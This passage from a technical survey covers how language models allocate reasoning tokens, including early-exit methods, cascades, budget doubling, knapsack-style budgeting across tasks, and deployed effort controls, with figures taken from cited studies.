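Accepting wrong answers is more damaging when a system makes many attempts. A check that accepts 5% of wrong answers has a 56% chance of accepting at least one in 16 independent wrong attempts. In Bae's experiments on Pythia-1.4B, the gain from past results fell from 11.1 points to 0.6 with this error rate. Rejecting 20% of right answers did not reduce the gain.

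### Wasted tokens and wrong answers

Reasoning about an easy question wastes 3,800 tokens in the example, or 15 cents at $40 per million. Answering a hard question directly saves those 15 cents but gives a wrong answer, whose cost depends on its use. If $q$ is the chance that direct mode will fail where reasoning would succeed, and $\lambda_E$ is the cost of a wrong answer, reasoning is worth its price when

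$$q\,\lambda_E > \$0.152$$

If a wrong answer costs $1, the service should reason whenever $q$ exceeds about 15%. If it costs $10, the threshold is 1.5%. A judge that weights the two errors equally will therefore select reasoning too rarely when wrong answers are expensive. Compared with always reasoning, using the judge in the example saves about $100 but gives 30 more wrong answers, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs less than $3.34.

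Zellinger and Thomson use the same kind of pricing but add a charge for waiting. They tested three reasoning and three conventional models on the hardest MATH problems. With no charge for waiting, the reasoning models were the better choice once a wrong answer cost more than 20 cents, according to the results section, though the abstract puts the threshold at 1 cent. They estimate that a wrong medical diagnosis costs the provider $333, based on malpractice payouts and how often errors lead to lawsuits. This estimate excludes the harm to the patient.

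Zellinger and Thomson also found that, with no charge for waiting, using the large model alone generally beat a cascade once a wrong answer cost more than 10 cents. At 50 cents per minute of waiting, the threshold rose to $10. One cascade still beat the large model at most waiting charges even when a wrong answer cost $10,000. Its small model, Llama-3.1-405B, was less accurate than some of the others but better at recognising its own mistakes. The same model also graded the answers in the experiment, which may have biased the results in its favour, though Zellinger and Thomson expect the effect to be small.

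### Starting with no estimate

A system can also avoid judging difficulty by starting with a small budget, $b$, and doubling it after each failure. Suppose the question needs $L$ tokens, with $b \le L$, and the attempt with budget $2^k b$ is the first to succeed. If $k$ is zero, the first budget was exactly enough. Otherwise the previous budget was too small, so $2^{k-1}b < L$, and the total is

$$b + 2b + \dots + 2^k b = (2^{k+1} - 1)\,b < 4 \times 2^{k-1}b < 4L$$

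The system therefore uses less than four times the $L$ tokens it needs, without knowing $L$ in advance. For a question that needs 4,100 tokens, successive budgets of 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 add up to 15,500, about 3.8 times as many as it needs. If the last attempt stops as soon as it succeeds, the total is 11,600, and the general limit falls from $4L$ to $3L$.

The first budget must be no larger than $L$ because a model may keep writing after it has the answer. In the "2 plus 3" example, QwQ had the answer after 39 tokens but used 901. With a first budget of 500, it would have used about 13 times as many tokens as the question needed.

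Knowing typical lengths even roughly can still save many tokens. On the 1,000 questions, starting at 200 tokens and doubling the limit after each failure would use 3,200,000 tokens, even if the final attempt at each question stopped as soon as it succeeded. The direct-first method uses 1,400,000 because it goes straight from 200 tokens to 4,000.

The required length can also vary from one attempt to the next. If half of all attempts need 500 tokens and the rest need 50,000, restarting with a 500-token budget until an attempt finishes takes 1,000 tokens on average. Doubling the budget after each failure takes more. Bae traces restarts to work on logic solvers, citing Luby and colleagues (1993).

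Doubling never ends on a question the model can't solve, so a service needs a ceiling. Doubling the budget from 500 tokens to a ceiling of 32,000 uses 63,500 tokens across all attempts, or $2.54 at the same price. The four-times limit also holds only if the service can recognise success, which it usually can't on open-ended tasks.

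## Adjusting effort during or after an attempt

When the budget doubles after each failure, the adjustment depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. The unfinished trace and the finished answer contain more evidence. Early exit uses the trace to decide when to stop, and a cascade uses the answer to decide whether to try again.

### Stopping on a confident trial answer

Yang et al. (2026), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, present DEER, a 2025 method that needs no training. The software watches the trace for words such as "Wait", which often mark a switch to a new line of thought. At each one, it pauses the trace and prompts the model for a trial answer. It then computes the model's confidence in that answer, which *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes as an average over the answer's $n$ tokens:

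$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_v\, p_k(v)$$

Here $p_k(v)$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $v$ at position $k$. If $C$ exceeds a threshold, the software closes the trace and the model writes its final answer. Otherwise, the software discards the trial answer and the model resumes reasoning from where it paused.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* ran DEER for comparison with a threshold of 0.9. At that setting, a three-token answer with top probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.76 would end the trace because the average is 0.91, despite the lower confidence in the third token.

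Across 11 models and 10 test sets, Yang et al. report that traces were 19.1% to 80.1% shorter on average, with accuracy gains of 0.3% to 5.0%. Later tests by developers of rival methods were less favourable to DEER. In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared DEER with their own method, DTSR, on five sets of mathematics and science questions. The table gives average accuracy, with average tokens in brackets.

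| Model | No early exit | DEER | DTSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% (6,510) | 79.3% (4,532) | 81.0% (4,428) |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4% (5,761) | 83.0% (4,367) | 84.8% (3,748) |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% (5,638) | 83.1% (4,318) | 84.6% (4,010) |

DEER cut tokens by 43% to 56% on grade-school problems, but by only 5% to 7% on graduate-level science. It therefore uses more tokens on harder questions without estimating their difficulty.

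DEER's weakness is that a model can be confident in a wrong trial answer. Qwen3 models are prone to this, so DEER also requires them to follow the trial answer with the marker that closes the trace. Xiang and colleagues tested each condition alone on MATH-500, and the marker gave higher accuracy than the confidence score. Whether a model would stop by itself seems to be better evidence of a right answer than the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

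On MATH-500, DEER shortened the output by 42% but raised the average time per question from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. Part of the delay came from the software, which made every question in a batch wait until all were ready for checking. A better implementation could avoid this wait, but the frequent checks also took time.

DTSR checks whether the reasoning is sufficient without using a trial answer. When a word such as "Wait" appears and at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check, the software gives the same model the question and the trace so far in a separate prompt. The model rates how sufficient the reasoning is from 0 to 100, and the trace ends only at 100. This took 1.9 seconds per question on MATH-500. Asking for the score inside the trace was less accurate (94.2% versus 95.0%) and used more tokens (3,254 versus 2,247).

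A sufficiency score could also work for essays and other long answers, from which software can't easily extract a trial answer, but the evidence so far is thin. DTSR more than halved the output on programming problems with little loss of accuracy. For open-ended questions, Xiang and colleagues give a worked example but no measured results.

### Updating a difficulty estimate at every step

DyCon, the method of Tu and colleagues, keeps the difficulty estimate but revises it throughout the trace. Its measure of difficulty is the number of tokens $r$ still to come before the trace ends. To build the estimator, the researchers ran each model on 600 MATH problems and recorded its activations at every paragraph break, along with $r$. They put $r$ on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1:

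$$d = \frac{\ln(1+r) - \ln(1+r_{\min})}{\ln(1+r_{\max}) - \ln(1+r_{\min})}$$

If $r$ ranged from 0 to 20,000, a step with 1,000 tokens remaining would have a difficulty of 0.70, and a step with 100 remaining would have a difficulty of 0.47. A weighted sum of the activations predicts $d$.

DyCon uses the prediction $\hat{d}$ to make words such as "Wait" less likely, without forcing the trace to end. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and lowering a logit by 1 divides the token's odds by about 2.7. If a reflection word's logit is $m$ above the average, DyCon lowers it by

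$$(1-\hat{d}) \times \begin{cases} m & \text{if } \hat{d} < \tau \\ \sqrt{m} & \text{if } \hat{d} \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.5 and $m$ is 16, the logit falls by 12 at an easy step with $\hat{d}$ of 0.25, which makes the word very unlikely. At a hard step with $\hat{d}$ of 0.75, it falls by only 1. The formula can discourage reflection to different degrees but can't encourage it.

The next table compares DyCon with DEER on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, in Tu and colleagues' own tests.

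| Model | No control | DEER | DyCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.0% (13,008) | 49.2% (9,839) | 53.3% (10,906) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.3% (21,493) | 66.7% (12,728) | 86.7% (18,867) |
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% (13,364) | 70.0% (10,087) | 73.3% (12,794) |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.7% (12,746) | 76.7% (7,619) | 76.7% (10,536) |

DyCon is the more conservative method. It saved 4% to 17% of tokens here and 10% to 27% on MATH-500, where accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the uncontrolled model. DEER saved more on AIME, but Qwen3-4B solved five fewer problems with it. On Qwen3-14B, DEER matched DyCon's accuracy with 28% fewer tokens. DyCon's estimator was fitted only to mathematics but also worked on other subjects. On programming problems, DyCon saved 5% to 16% of tokens, and accuracy changed by at most one point.

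It is unclear from these results how much the updating contributes. When Tu and colleagues replaced the changing estimate with one constant for all questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. But this change also removed any differences between questions and cut output to 7,738 tokens, so the lower score may come from suppressing too much. A fairer test would set a separate estimate for each question at the start, hold it fixed, and match the number of tokens.

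Like the predictor in Budget Guidance, DyCon's estimator learns from complete traces, including the overthinking in them. Removing the redundant traces from the 600 examples made DyCon worse, however, perhaps because the estimator needs examples of redundant reasoning.

### Cascades and fluent wrong answers

On GSM8K, the cascade of Nie and colleagues checks only whether a direct answer ends by itself within 256 tokens. Of 1,319 direct answers from Qwen3-8B, 1,171 (88.8%) did, and 1,106 of those (94.4%) were right. The cascade passed the 148 questions with unfinished answers to reasoning mode.

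What the second attempt achieved depended on its cap. The table counts how it changed the results on those 148 questions.

| Cap in reasoning mode | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Overall accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 22 | 37 | 86.4% | 204 |
| 1,024 | 53 | 11 | 90.7% | 248 |
| 2,048 | 78 | 1 | 93.3% | 287 |

With the 512-token cap, the cascade did worse than direct mode alone, which scored 87.5%. It also did worse than direct mode with Qwen3.5-27B on 200 questions. There, 97.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it got only 3 of the 80 questions it passed on to reasoning right, because the cap cut off nearly all the reasoning traces.

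Even the best result in the table is less impressive than it looks, because direct mode with a 512-token cap scored 93.1% using 152 tokens, about half as many as the cascade. The accepted answers would be the same under the higher cap, so direct mode must have answered about 122 of the 148 remaining questions correctly once it had room to finish. Most of the answers the check flagged were therefore long ones that were on track to be correct.

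The more serious problem is the 65 wrong answers that finished within 256 tokens and so passed the check. Direct mode got about 91 questions wrong with 512 tokens, so these 65 make up roughly 70% of its real mistakes. The cascade never retries them, so a larger budget for the second attempt can't help, and the cascade's accuracy can't exceed 95.1%.

The 94.4% figure is high mainly because GSM8K is easy for this model. Direct mode finished early on about 90% of the questions it could get right, but also on about 70% of those it got wrong. If the same rates held on a task where direct mode was right half the time, only 56% of the accepted answers would be right. The check could be worthless on factual questions, since a wrong answer, such as the wrong city, can take as few tokens as the right one.

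Checking whether several attempts agree gives better evidence. On MATH-500, Nie and colleagues sampled five direct answers and accepted the most common one if at least three matched. Otherwise, they used the answer from an attempt with separate budgets for reasoning and answering.

| Outcome of the vote | Questions | Vote right | Separate-budget attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three agree | 415 | 88.9% | 83.1% |
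| Fewer agree | 85 | 16.5% | 57.6% |

The combination scored 83.6%, compared with 76.6% for the vote alone and 78.8% for the separate-budget attempt alone. It still accepted 46 wrong answers, because a model that misreads a problem can misread it the same way three times. It also saved no tokens, since the five direct answers averaged 2,685 tokens, slightly more than one reasoning attempt with a 4,096-token cap, and the whole procedure averaged 3,499. Agreement is therefore a reasonable check for raising accuracy, but it uses the tokens that a short first attempt is meant to save. Where one exists, a proof checker or a good set of program tests avoids both the repeated misreadings and the extra tokens.

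### Budgets for each step

Another response to uneven difficulty is to divide the question. In *Plan and Budget*, Lin and colleagues have a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, split each question into sub-questions and score the difficulty of each. With a total budget $B$, sub-question $j$ gets

$$b_j = \frac{w_j\,\rho_j}{\sum_k w_k\,\rho_k}\,B$$

where $w_j$ is its share of the difficulty scores and $\rho_j$ is a weight that usually favours early positions. Take three sub-questions with scores of 2, 3 and 1, position weights of 3, 2 and 1, and 1,000 tokens. The products are 6, 6 and 1, so the budgets are 461, 461 and 76 tokens. The main model receives these numbers in its prompt. The position weights are a rule of thumb. Lin and colleagues derive an ideal allocation from how fast uncertainty falls on each sub-question, but measuring that would take more sampling than the method is meant to save.

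The difficulty scores contributed very little of the saving on MATH-500. The next table gives the average tokens used by a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Instructions to the model | Average tokens |
|---|---|
| No plan and no budget | 2,287 |
| Total budget | 1,811 |
| Plan and total budget | 1,661 |
| Plan and equal budgets | 1,575 |
| Plan and budgets weighted by difficulty | 1,558 |
| The same, also favouring early steps | 1,469 to 1,530 |

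Weighting by difficulty saved 17 tokens, which is less than the variation between runs. Most of the reduction in tokens came from stating a budget and having a plan. The full method was 34% to 42% faster than running without a budget on three models, but only 7% to 9% faster than stating a total budget in the prompt.

*Thinking Economically* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the number of steps instead. A router labels each question short, medium or long, and the prompt specifies a matching number of steps, such as three to four. The labels come from the shortest correct solution by a different model, Qwen-Max, so they don't measure how difficult the question is for the answering model. During training, the method also gives each step its own token budget to teach the model to write easy steps briefly, but it doesn't enforce these budgets at inference.

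On 78 MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.1%, a gain of only two problems, and average length fell from 482 tokens to 327. On 462 GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 95.2% and average length fell from 283 tokens to 211. The router added almost nothing on GSM8K, since asking for the fewest steps on every question gave 95.0% with 173 tokens.

Both methods still depend on advance estimates, but for smaller pieces of work. Plan-and-Budget sets the budget for every sub-question before the model answers any of them, so it doesn't adjust later budgets if an early sub-question proves unexpectedly hard. DEER and DyCon can respond to unexpected difficulty if their signals reflect the attempt in progress.

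### Does the signal come from the attempt or the problem?

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) questions that assumption. Many studies train probes on activations from a reasoning trace and report that the probes predict success well, sometimes after only four tokens. But a probe can score well by recognising an easy problem, without detecting anything about how the attempt is going.

Suppose that half the problems in a test have a 90% success rate and half have a 10% rate. A probe that only tells the two kinds apart reaches an AUROC of 0.90. Yet it gives every attempt at the same problem the same forecast, so it can't pick out the attempts that will fail. Bulut separates the two abilities by splitting the pairs of successes and failures that AUROC compares:

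$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

The share $\lambda$ is the fraction of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. A forecast based only on the problem has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these pairs. In studies with one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, so even a very high AUROC is no evidence that the forecast uses information specific to the attempt.

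To show how well difficulty alone predicts success, Bulut predicted the outcomes of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 using only the results of other attempts at the same problem. Usually there was just one other attempt. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that studies of probes report.

Bulut then rebuilt one of those probes, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. After four tokens, the probe scored 0.849 across problems. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, it scored 0.496, no better than chance. It did no better at any of the ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens. A new probe trained only on differences between attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 at best.

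That small remaining signal came mostly from three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered almost without reasoning. Nie and colleagues' check would be most likely to accept these answers.

In a separate experiment on how much a partly written trace helps, Bulut cut the traces of two small models on 89 MATH problems, had each model continue from the cut, and compared the results with fresh attempts that could use the same total number of tokens. Fresh attempts failed to match continuing the trace in only one of the 178 combinations of model and problem. In 84 of them, neither continuing nor restarting with 4,096 tokens worked reliably, so the fairer count is one in 94.

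Continuing still used tokens more efficiently than restarting. In all nine cases with an exactly matched budget, it succeeded more often, typically by about 31 percentage points. Discarding a long trace therefore wastes tokens, but there is usually another way to reach a solution.

The restarts also distinguished problems that needed more tokens from problems beyond the model's ability. Ministral-3 solved 0% of the harder problems with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4 stayed between 10% and 12%. A service could run this test on a sample of its own questions before deciding whether to pay for a larger budget.

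These findings undermine the use of early exit to abandon an attempt in its first few hundred tokens because a probe predicts failure. If the probe responds only to the problem, the service could have made the same decision before starting. The evidence is limited to mathematics and fairly small models, and Bulut's preregistered test of early signals was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

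DEER is less exposed to this problem because it checks a trial answer, often thousands of tokens into the trace. Its goal is also different, because a good stopping rule depends on whether more reasoning would change the answer. Stopping is right even when the answer is wrong, if it would have stayed wrong. Bulut leaves open whether signals at such points reflect the attempt, but predicts that the reported results for probes at these points will shrink once researchers control for difficulty. DyCon has a similar gap. Its estimator explains about 80% of the variation in remaining length, but that figure combines steps from many problems, and some of it must come from distinguishing problems with long traces from those with short ones.

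If DEER cuts tokens by a quarter and loses 1.4 points of accuracy, those results stand whatever its signal reflects. It is still unclear whether the pauses and trial answers are necessary. Researchers could test this by running DEER many times on each question, capping other attempts at that question at DEER's average stopping point, and comparing accuracy. If accuracy were equal, a good estimate of the tokens each question needs would work as well as DEER without interrupting the trace.

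## Dividing one budget among several tasks

An agent often has one token budget for several tasks, such as code changes to review under one usage limit. Tokens it uses on one task are unavailable for the others. An agent that uses 8,000 tokens on a task it cannot solve may also fail two easy ones because it has too few tokens left. It therefore has to choose which tasks to attempt, in what order, and when to abandon one. Anthropic's task budgets, covered in the next section, set a similar limit for one long job.

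### The knapsack problem

Mathematicians call this kind of choice a knapsack problem, after the task of packing a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. Here the items are tasks, their weights are token costs, and the capacity is the budget $B$. Let $v_i$ be the points that task $i$ is worth and $c_i$ the tokens it takes. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model can solve the task and 0 if it can't, and let $x_i$ be 1 if the model attempts it and 0 if it doesn't. The best plan is the one that achieves

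$$\max_{x} \sum_i v_i\, y_i\, x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i\, x_i \le B$$

Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens for four tasks.

| Task | Points | Tokens taken | Solvable | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 7 | 6,000 | yes | 1.17 |
| E | 5 | 5,000 | yes | 1.00 |
| F | 5 | 5,000 | yes | 1.00 |
| G | 9 | 8,000 | no | 0 |

Starting with the task worth the most points means starting with G, which wastes 8,000 tokens. Starting with the task worth the most points per token is a good rule of thumb, but here it means starting with D, which leaves too few tokens for E or F. The best choice is E and F, which together earn 10 points. If all tasks are worth the same, the best plan is to skip the unsolvable ones and attempt the rest, starting with those that need the fewest tokens, until the budget runs out.

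The forecasts of success discussed earlier help the model estimate only $y_i$. It must also estimate $c_i$ and compare the tasks. It can abandon a task that is taking too long, but it can't recover the tokens already used.

### Plans made before any attempt

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested whether models can make a good plan before attempting any problems. They used 20 models in 30 configurations, since ten ran both with and without extended reasoning. The newest models included GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5 and the Qwen 3.5 family. The 1,299 problems covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

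Each model first attempted every problem once, separately, and the researchers recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. They then gave the model groups of about 30 problems, with each problem worth one point. In the main test, the budget for a group was half the tokens the model had used on those problems in its first attempts. The model had to list the problems it would attempt, in order, and allocate tokens to each.

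The researchers scored the plans from the recorded results, in two ways. With advisory allocations, each problem uses its recorded cost, whatever the plan allowed for it. With binding allocations, a solved problem counts only if the plan gave it at least its recorded cost, and the whole allocation comes out of the budget either way. The efficiency of a plan that scores $V$ points is

$$\eta = \frac{V - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{oracle}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

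where $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average score when the model attempts the problems in random order, and $V_{\text{oracle}}$ is the best possible score given the recorded results. Random order therefore has an efficiency of 0 and the oracle an efficiency of 1.

Mean efficiency was 0.10 with advisory allocations and −0.60 with binding ones. If random order solved 6 problems and the oracle 12, plans with these scores would solve 6.6 and 2.4 problems. The plans missed 50% of the oracle's points with advisory allocations and 88% with binding ones. The random reference uses the advisory rule in both cases, so each of its problems gets exactly the tokens it needs. A negative score with binding allocations therefore doesn't mean that a plan is worse than a random plan with binding allocations.

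Most of the loss came from allocating too few tokens. In one set of plans, 80% of the selected problems got less than their recorded token use, typically by a factor of four. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta rescored these plans with different allocations, keeping the same problems, order and total budget.

| Allocation | Efficiency | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, binding | −0.57 | 0% |
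| Equal shares, binding | −0.13 | 57% |
| Recorded cost plus 20%, binding | 0.12 | 89% |
| Advisory | 0.21 | 100% |

A planner could divide the budget equally without knowing anything about the problems, and equal shares still did much better than the models' own estimates. It could not use the recorded token counts, because it wouldn't have them yet.

Problems the model couldn't solve don't explain the poor allocations. For ten configurations, the researchers made new groups containing only problems the model had already solved, and efficiency with binding allocations was still negative in 66 of 71 groups. Given two problems, the models put the one that took fewer tokens first 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random order, so they could partly predict which would take longer. They were mainly weak at estimating how many tokens a problem would take. Similarly, when models forecast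 success, their rankings are often better than their stated probabilities.

Extended reasoning generally raised accuracy but didn't consistently improve the plans. It helped models recognise questions that can't be answered from the information given. In the ten models tested both with and without extended reasoning, the share of such questions left out of the plan rose from 26% without it to 47% with it.

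Scoring from recorded results assumes that a model would write the same solution whatever its allocation. To check this, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta reran three models and told them the allocation for each problem. GLM 5.1's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 17.1%, and the other two models also improved. Some of the improvement may be chance, and some of the original attempts may have failed because they hit the 4,096-token limit that applied outside programming. But the models stayed within their allocations on only 6% to 37% of the problems, so enforcing the allocations would still have cut off most attempts.

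Letting a model revise its plan after each result might help, but replanning can use a lot of tokens. In a small test on AIME problems, the same three models read and wrote, on average, three times as many tokens for replanning as they wrote while solving. Two solved more problems than with a fixed plan, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell from 7.5 to 6.0.

### Allocation while solving

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, let models divide the budget as they worked. They built exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics problems and showed the model how many points each problem was worth. The model wrote one reasoning trace for the whole exam under a single cap, and could skip questions, reorder them or return to them. They then asked for the final answers separately, and these did not count toward the budget. They tested five open models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill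 series, as well as preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

The table gives average rank correlations, based on which question each part of the trace mentions.

| Quantities compared | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of solving and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Tokens used and position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens used and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
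| Tokens used and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used fewer tokens on later ones, while point values had little effect. Harder questions got more tokens, but this link weakened as the exams got longer. In 20-question exams, the open models did substantial work on 8.1 questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on only 4.7.

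Working in order is as good as any other order if all questions are worth the same and the model can't tell which are easy. To find out whether the models chose well, Fan and colleagues had each model answer every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They then ranked the questions by points per token used, counting those the model got wrong as zero.

They then looked at ten-question exams with random point values and the easiest questions first. The questions a model worked on overlapped by 59% with an equal number of the best-value questions, exactly as expected by chance, and by 76% with the earliest questions. On these exams, 32% of reasoning tokens went to questions that the model had also failed with the large budget, ranging from 18% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro to 51% for the smallest model. Some of these questions may still have been worth trying, since one failed attempt doesn't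 show that a model can never solve a problem.

Following the given order did the most harm when the easy questions were worth the most points but came last. Putting them last instead of first lowered the scores of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro by 16 and 19 percentage points. The five open models lost at most 2.6 percentage points, and three of them gained. The Qwen3 models largely stopped following the given order when the easy questions came last, while the DeepSeek-V4 models mostly kept to it.

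The researchers also compared the shared budget with an equal split, in which the model answered each question in a separate prompt with an equal share of the tokens. On average, models using the shared budget scored 2.6 points higher with 5 questions, 0.4 points lower with 10, and 5.0 points lower with 20. All seven models did worse with the shared budget at 20 questions. Separate prompts also remove any distraction from the other questions, so poor allocation may explain only part of the loss.

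Telling the models to plan their token use led them to spread tokens across more questions. In 20-question exams, the share of questions on which the open models did substantial work rose from 40% to 54%. But they still mostly followed the given order, and the correlation between the tokens used on a question and its point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. A hint that they could skip questions increased coverage less, and a hint about rechecking answers didn't help.

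Four of the models followed the given order even more closely when predicting the output of short Python functions, with a correlation of 0.99. In exams of 20 such questions, they did substantial work on only four or five. But this is weak evidence that they allocated tokens badly, because the 3,000-token budget was enough for only about three typical questions.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were not tested on these exams or in TRIAGE. On the spatial puzzles described earlier, Astra adjusted its reasoning length to difficulty much more than Claude did. But each puzzle was a separate task, so the result doesn't show whether Astra would give up on one task to save tokens for another.

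### Training a model to divide its budget

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to divide one token budget among several problems. Each test contains one grade-school problem, one from MATH and one from AIME. The model sees all three at once but must answer them in the given order, within a total of 512 or 1,024 tokens. It can skip a problem by answering "NA". They describe this as a knapsack problem with several possible levels of effort for each task, uncertain token use and rewards, and a fixed order.

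They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small conventional model, and fine-tuned it to write a cost level before each solution. The levels stand for fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, more than 512, or a skip. The researchers set the levels from the lengths of correct solutions, and used the skip level for problems that the model failed in every sample. They then applied reinforcement learning to whole papers with a budget of 1,024 tokens, using the reward

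$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is right and its predicted cost level matches its actual length}]$$

A correct answer of the wrong length earns no points. Skipping a problem also earns none, whereas BET rewards abstaining on problems that no rollout solves. Here, the incentive to skip comes from the shared budget, because the model can use the saved tokens to earn a point on a later problem.

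The table gives average scores out of 3 on papers that put the AIME problem first.

| Model | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

Not all of this gain comes from better allocation. The original model scores the same with 2,048 tokens as with 4,096, so it is no longer short of tokens, yet the trained model still scores 0.49 higher. That part of the gain probably comes from better mathematics or formatting. When the limit falls from 4,096 tokens to 512, the original model loses 77% of its score and the trained model loses 18%, which shows the effect of the budget more clearly.

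The trained model saves tokens partly by writing shorter solutions. In one example, the fine-tuned version used about 297 tokens on the first two problems and ran out during the third. After reinforcement learning, the model used 183 tokens on the first two and got all three right.

The cost levels helped mainly at 512 tokens, a tighter budget than in training. Zhao and colleagues trained another version with both stages but without the levels, rewarding only right answers. It scored 0.68 with 512 tokens, compared with 0.93 for the full method. With 1,024 tokens, it scored slightly higher than the full method, 1.19 against 1.12.

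The predicted level matched the actual length 87% to 92% of the time. This probably overstates how well the model can forecast, because the reward also teaches it to write to the length it predicted. A wrong prediction can still use up the whole budget. On one test paper with a 512-token budget, the model skipped the AIME problem and predicted a short solution to the second, which asked for the smallest five-digit palindrome divisible by 11. It then tested palindromes one by one until the budget ran out, and never reached the easy third problem.

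Planning without training gave mixed results. With 512 tokens and the AIME problem first, the original model's score rose only from 0.15 to 0.16 when Jev predicted the cost levels for it. On multiple-choice exam papers with the hardest question first and a 256-token budget, the same approach raised the score from 0.06 to 0.97, and a version trained for that task reached 1.38. The trained mathematics model also scored much higher than the original on papers of four and five problems, despite training only on papers of three. None of these experiments involved training a model that writes long reasoning traces, so it remains unclear whether the method would work for one.

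### Allocation by an outside system

A system outside the model can avoid planning errors and the effects of question order by putting a penalty on compute and choosing the amount for each question separately, as in the second form of the allocation problem. Zhai and colleagues tested their majority-vote version of this method on 200 MATH questions, using a small trained classifier to choose 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples for each.

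When the budget allowed three samples per question on average, the best allocation gave only one sample to between 63% and 69% of the MATH questions. Most of these were either easy or too hard for the model to solve. The larger allocations went mainly to questions of medium difficulty. The table gives accuracy at this budget.

| Model | Same number for every question | Random mix | Trained classifier | Oracle |
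|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.7% | 53.4% | 57.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.4% | 48.7% | 52.6% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.1% | 51.5% | 55.4% | 56.8% |

The baseline in the first column is weak. It used two samples because three was not one of the options, and a vote between two answers is no better than a single answer. The random mix is a fairer comparison because it used almost the full budget. The classifier beat the random mix by about 4 points with slightly fewer samples.

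The gain on new questions may be smaller, because the scores appear to include the 80% of questions used to train the classifier. The evidence for this is that the oracle's average number of samples in this comparison equals its average over all 200 questions. In a separate test that pooled the three models' data and split it at random, the classifier matched the oracle's choice 82% of the time, and its accuracy was 1.9 points below the oracle's. Always choosing one sample matched the oracle's choice about 75% of the time, and its accuracy was 7.0 points below the oracle's. Even in this test, the same question could appear in both the training and test data, paired with a different model or budget.

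A per-token penalty also controls only average use. If a batch contains unusually many questions of medium difficulty, the system will exceed its budget unless it raises the penalty or drops some questions.

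## Effort controls in deployed models

In a commercial system, the application developer, a router or the model itself can judge how much reasoning a task needs. In 2025, Anthropic had developers set a fixed number of reasoning tokens, while OpenAI put a router in ChatGPT. By late 2026, both companies had moved to similar arrangements, in which a person picks an effort level and the model decides how much to reason on each request.

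| Control | What a person sets | Who or what judges each task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reasoning budget (older Claude models) | A number of tokens | The developer, in advance |
| Router (ChatGPT, from 2025) | Nothing | A separate component, before the answer |
| Effort level (current Claude and GPT models) | A level | The model, on each request |
| Task budget (most current Claude models) | A total for a whole job | The model, as it works |

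### From a fixed budget to adaptive thinking

Developers set Anthropic's fixed budget with a setting called budget_tokens, and had to choose the number before they knew what users would ask. An application that handled both quick factual questions and difficult debugging therefore needed either a compromise budget or its own way of telling the two apart.

Anthropic replaced this setting in stages. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) accepts both a token budget and an effort level. Later models have adaptive thinking, in which the model, without a reasoning budget from the developer, determines whether and how long to reason. On Claude Opus 5, developers can still turn reasoning off at high effort or below. On Opus 5.5, adaptive thinking is always on, so effort is the main control, though the model may skip reasoning on a simple request.

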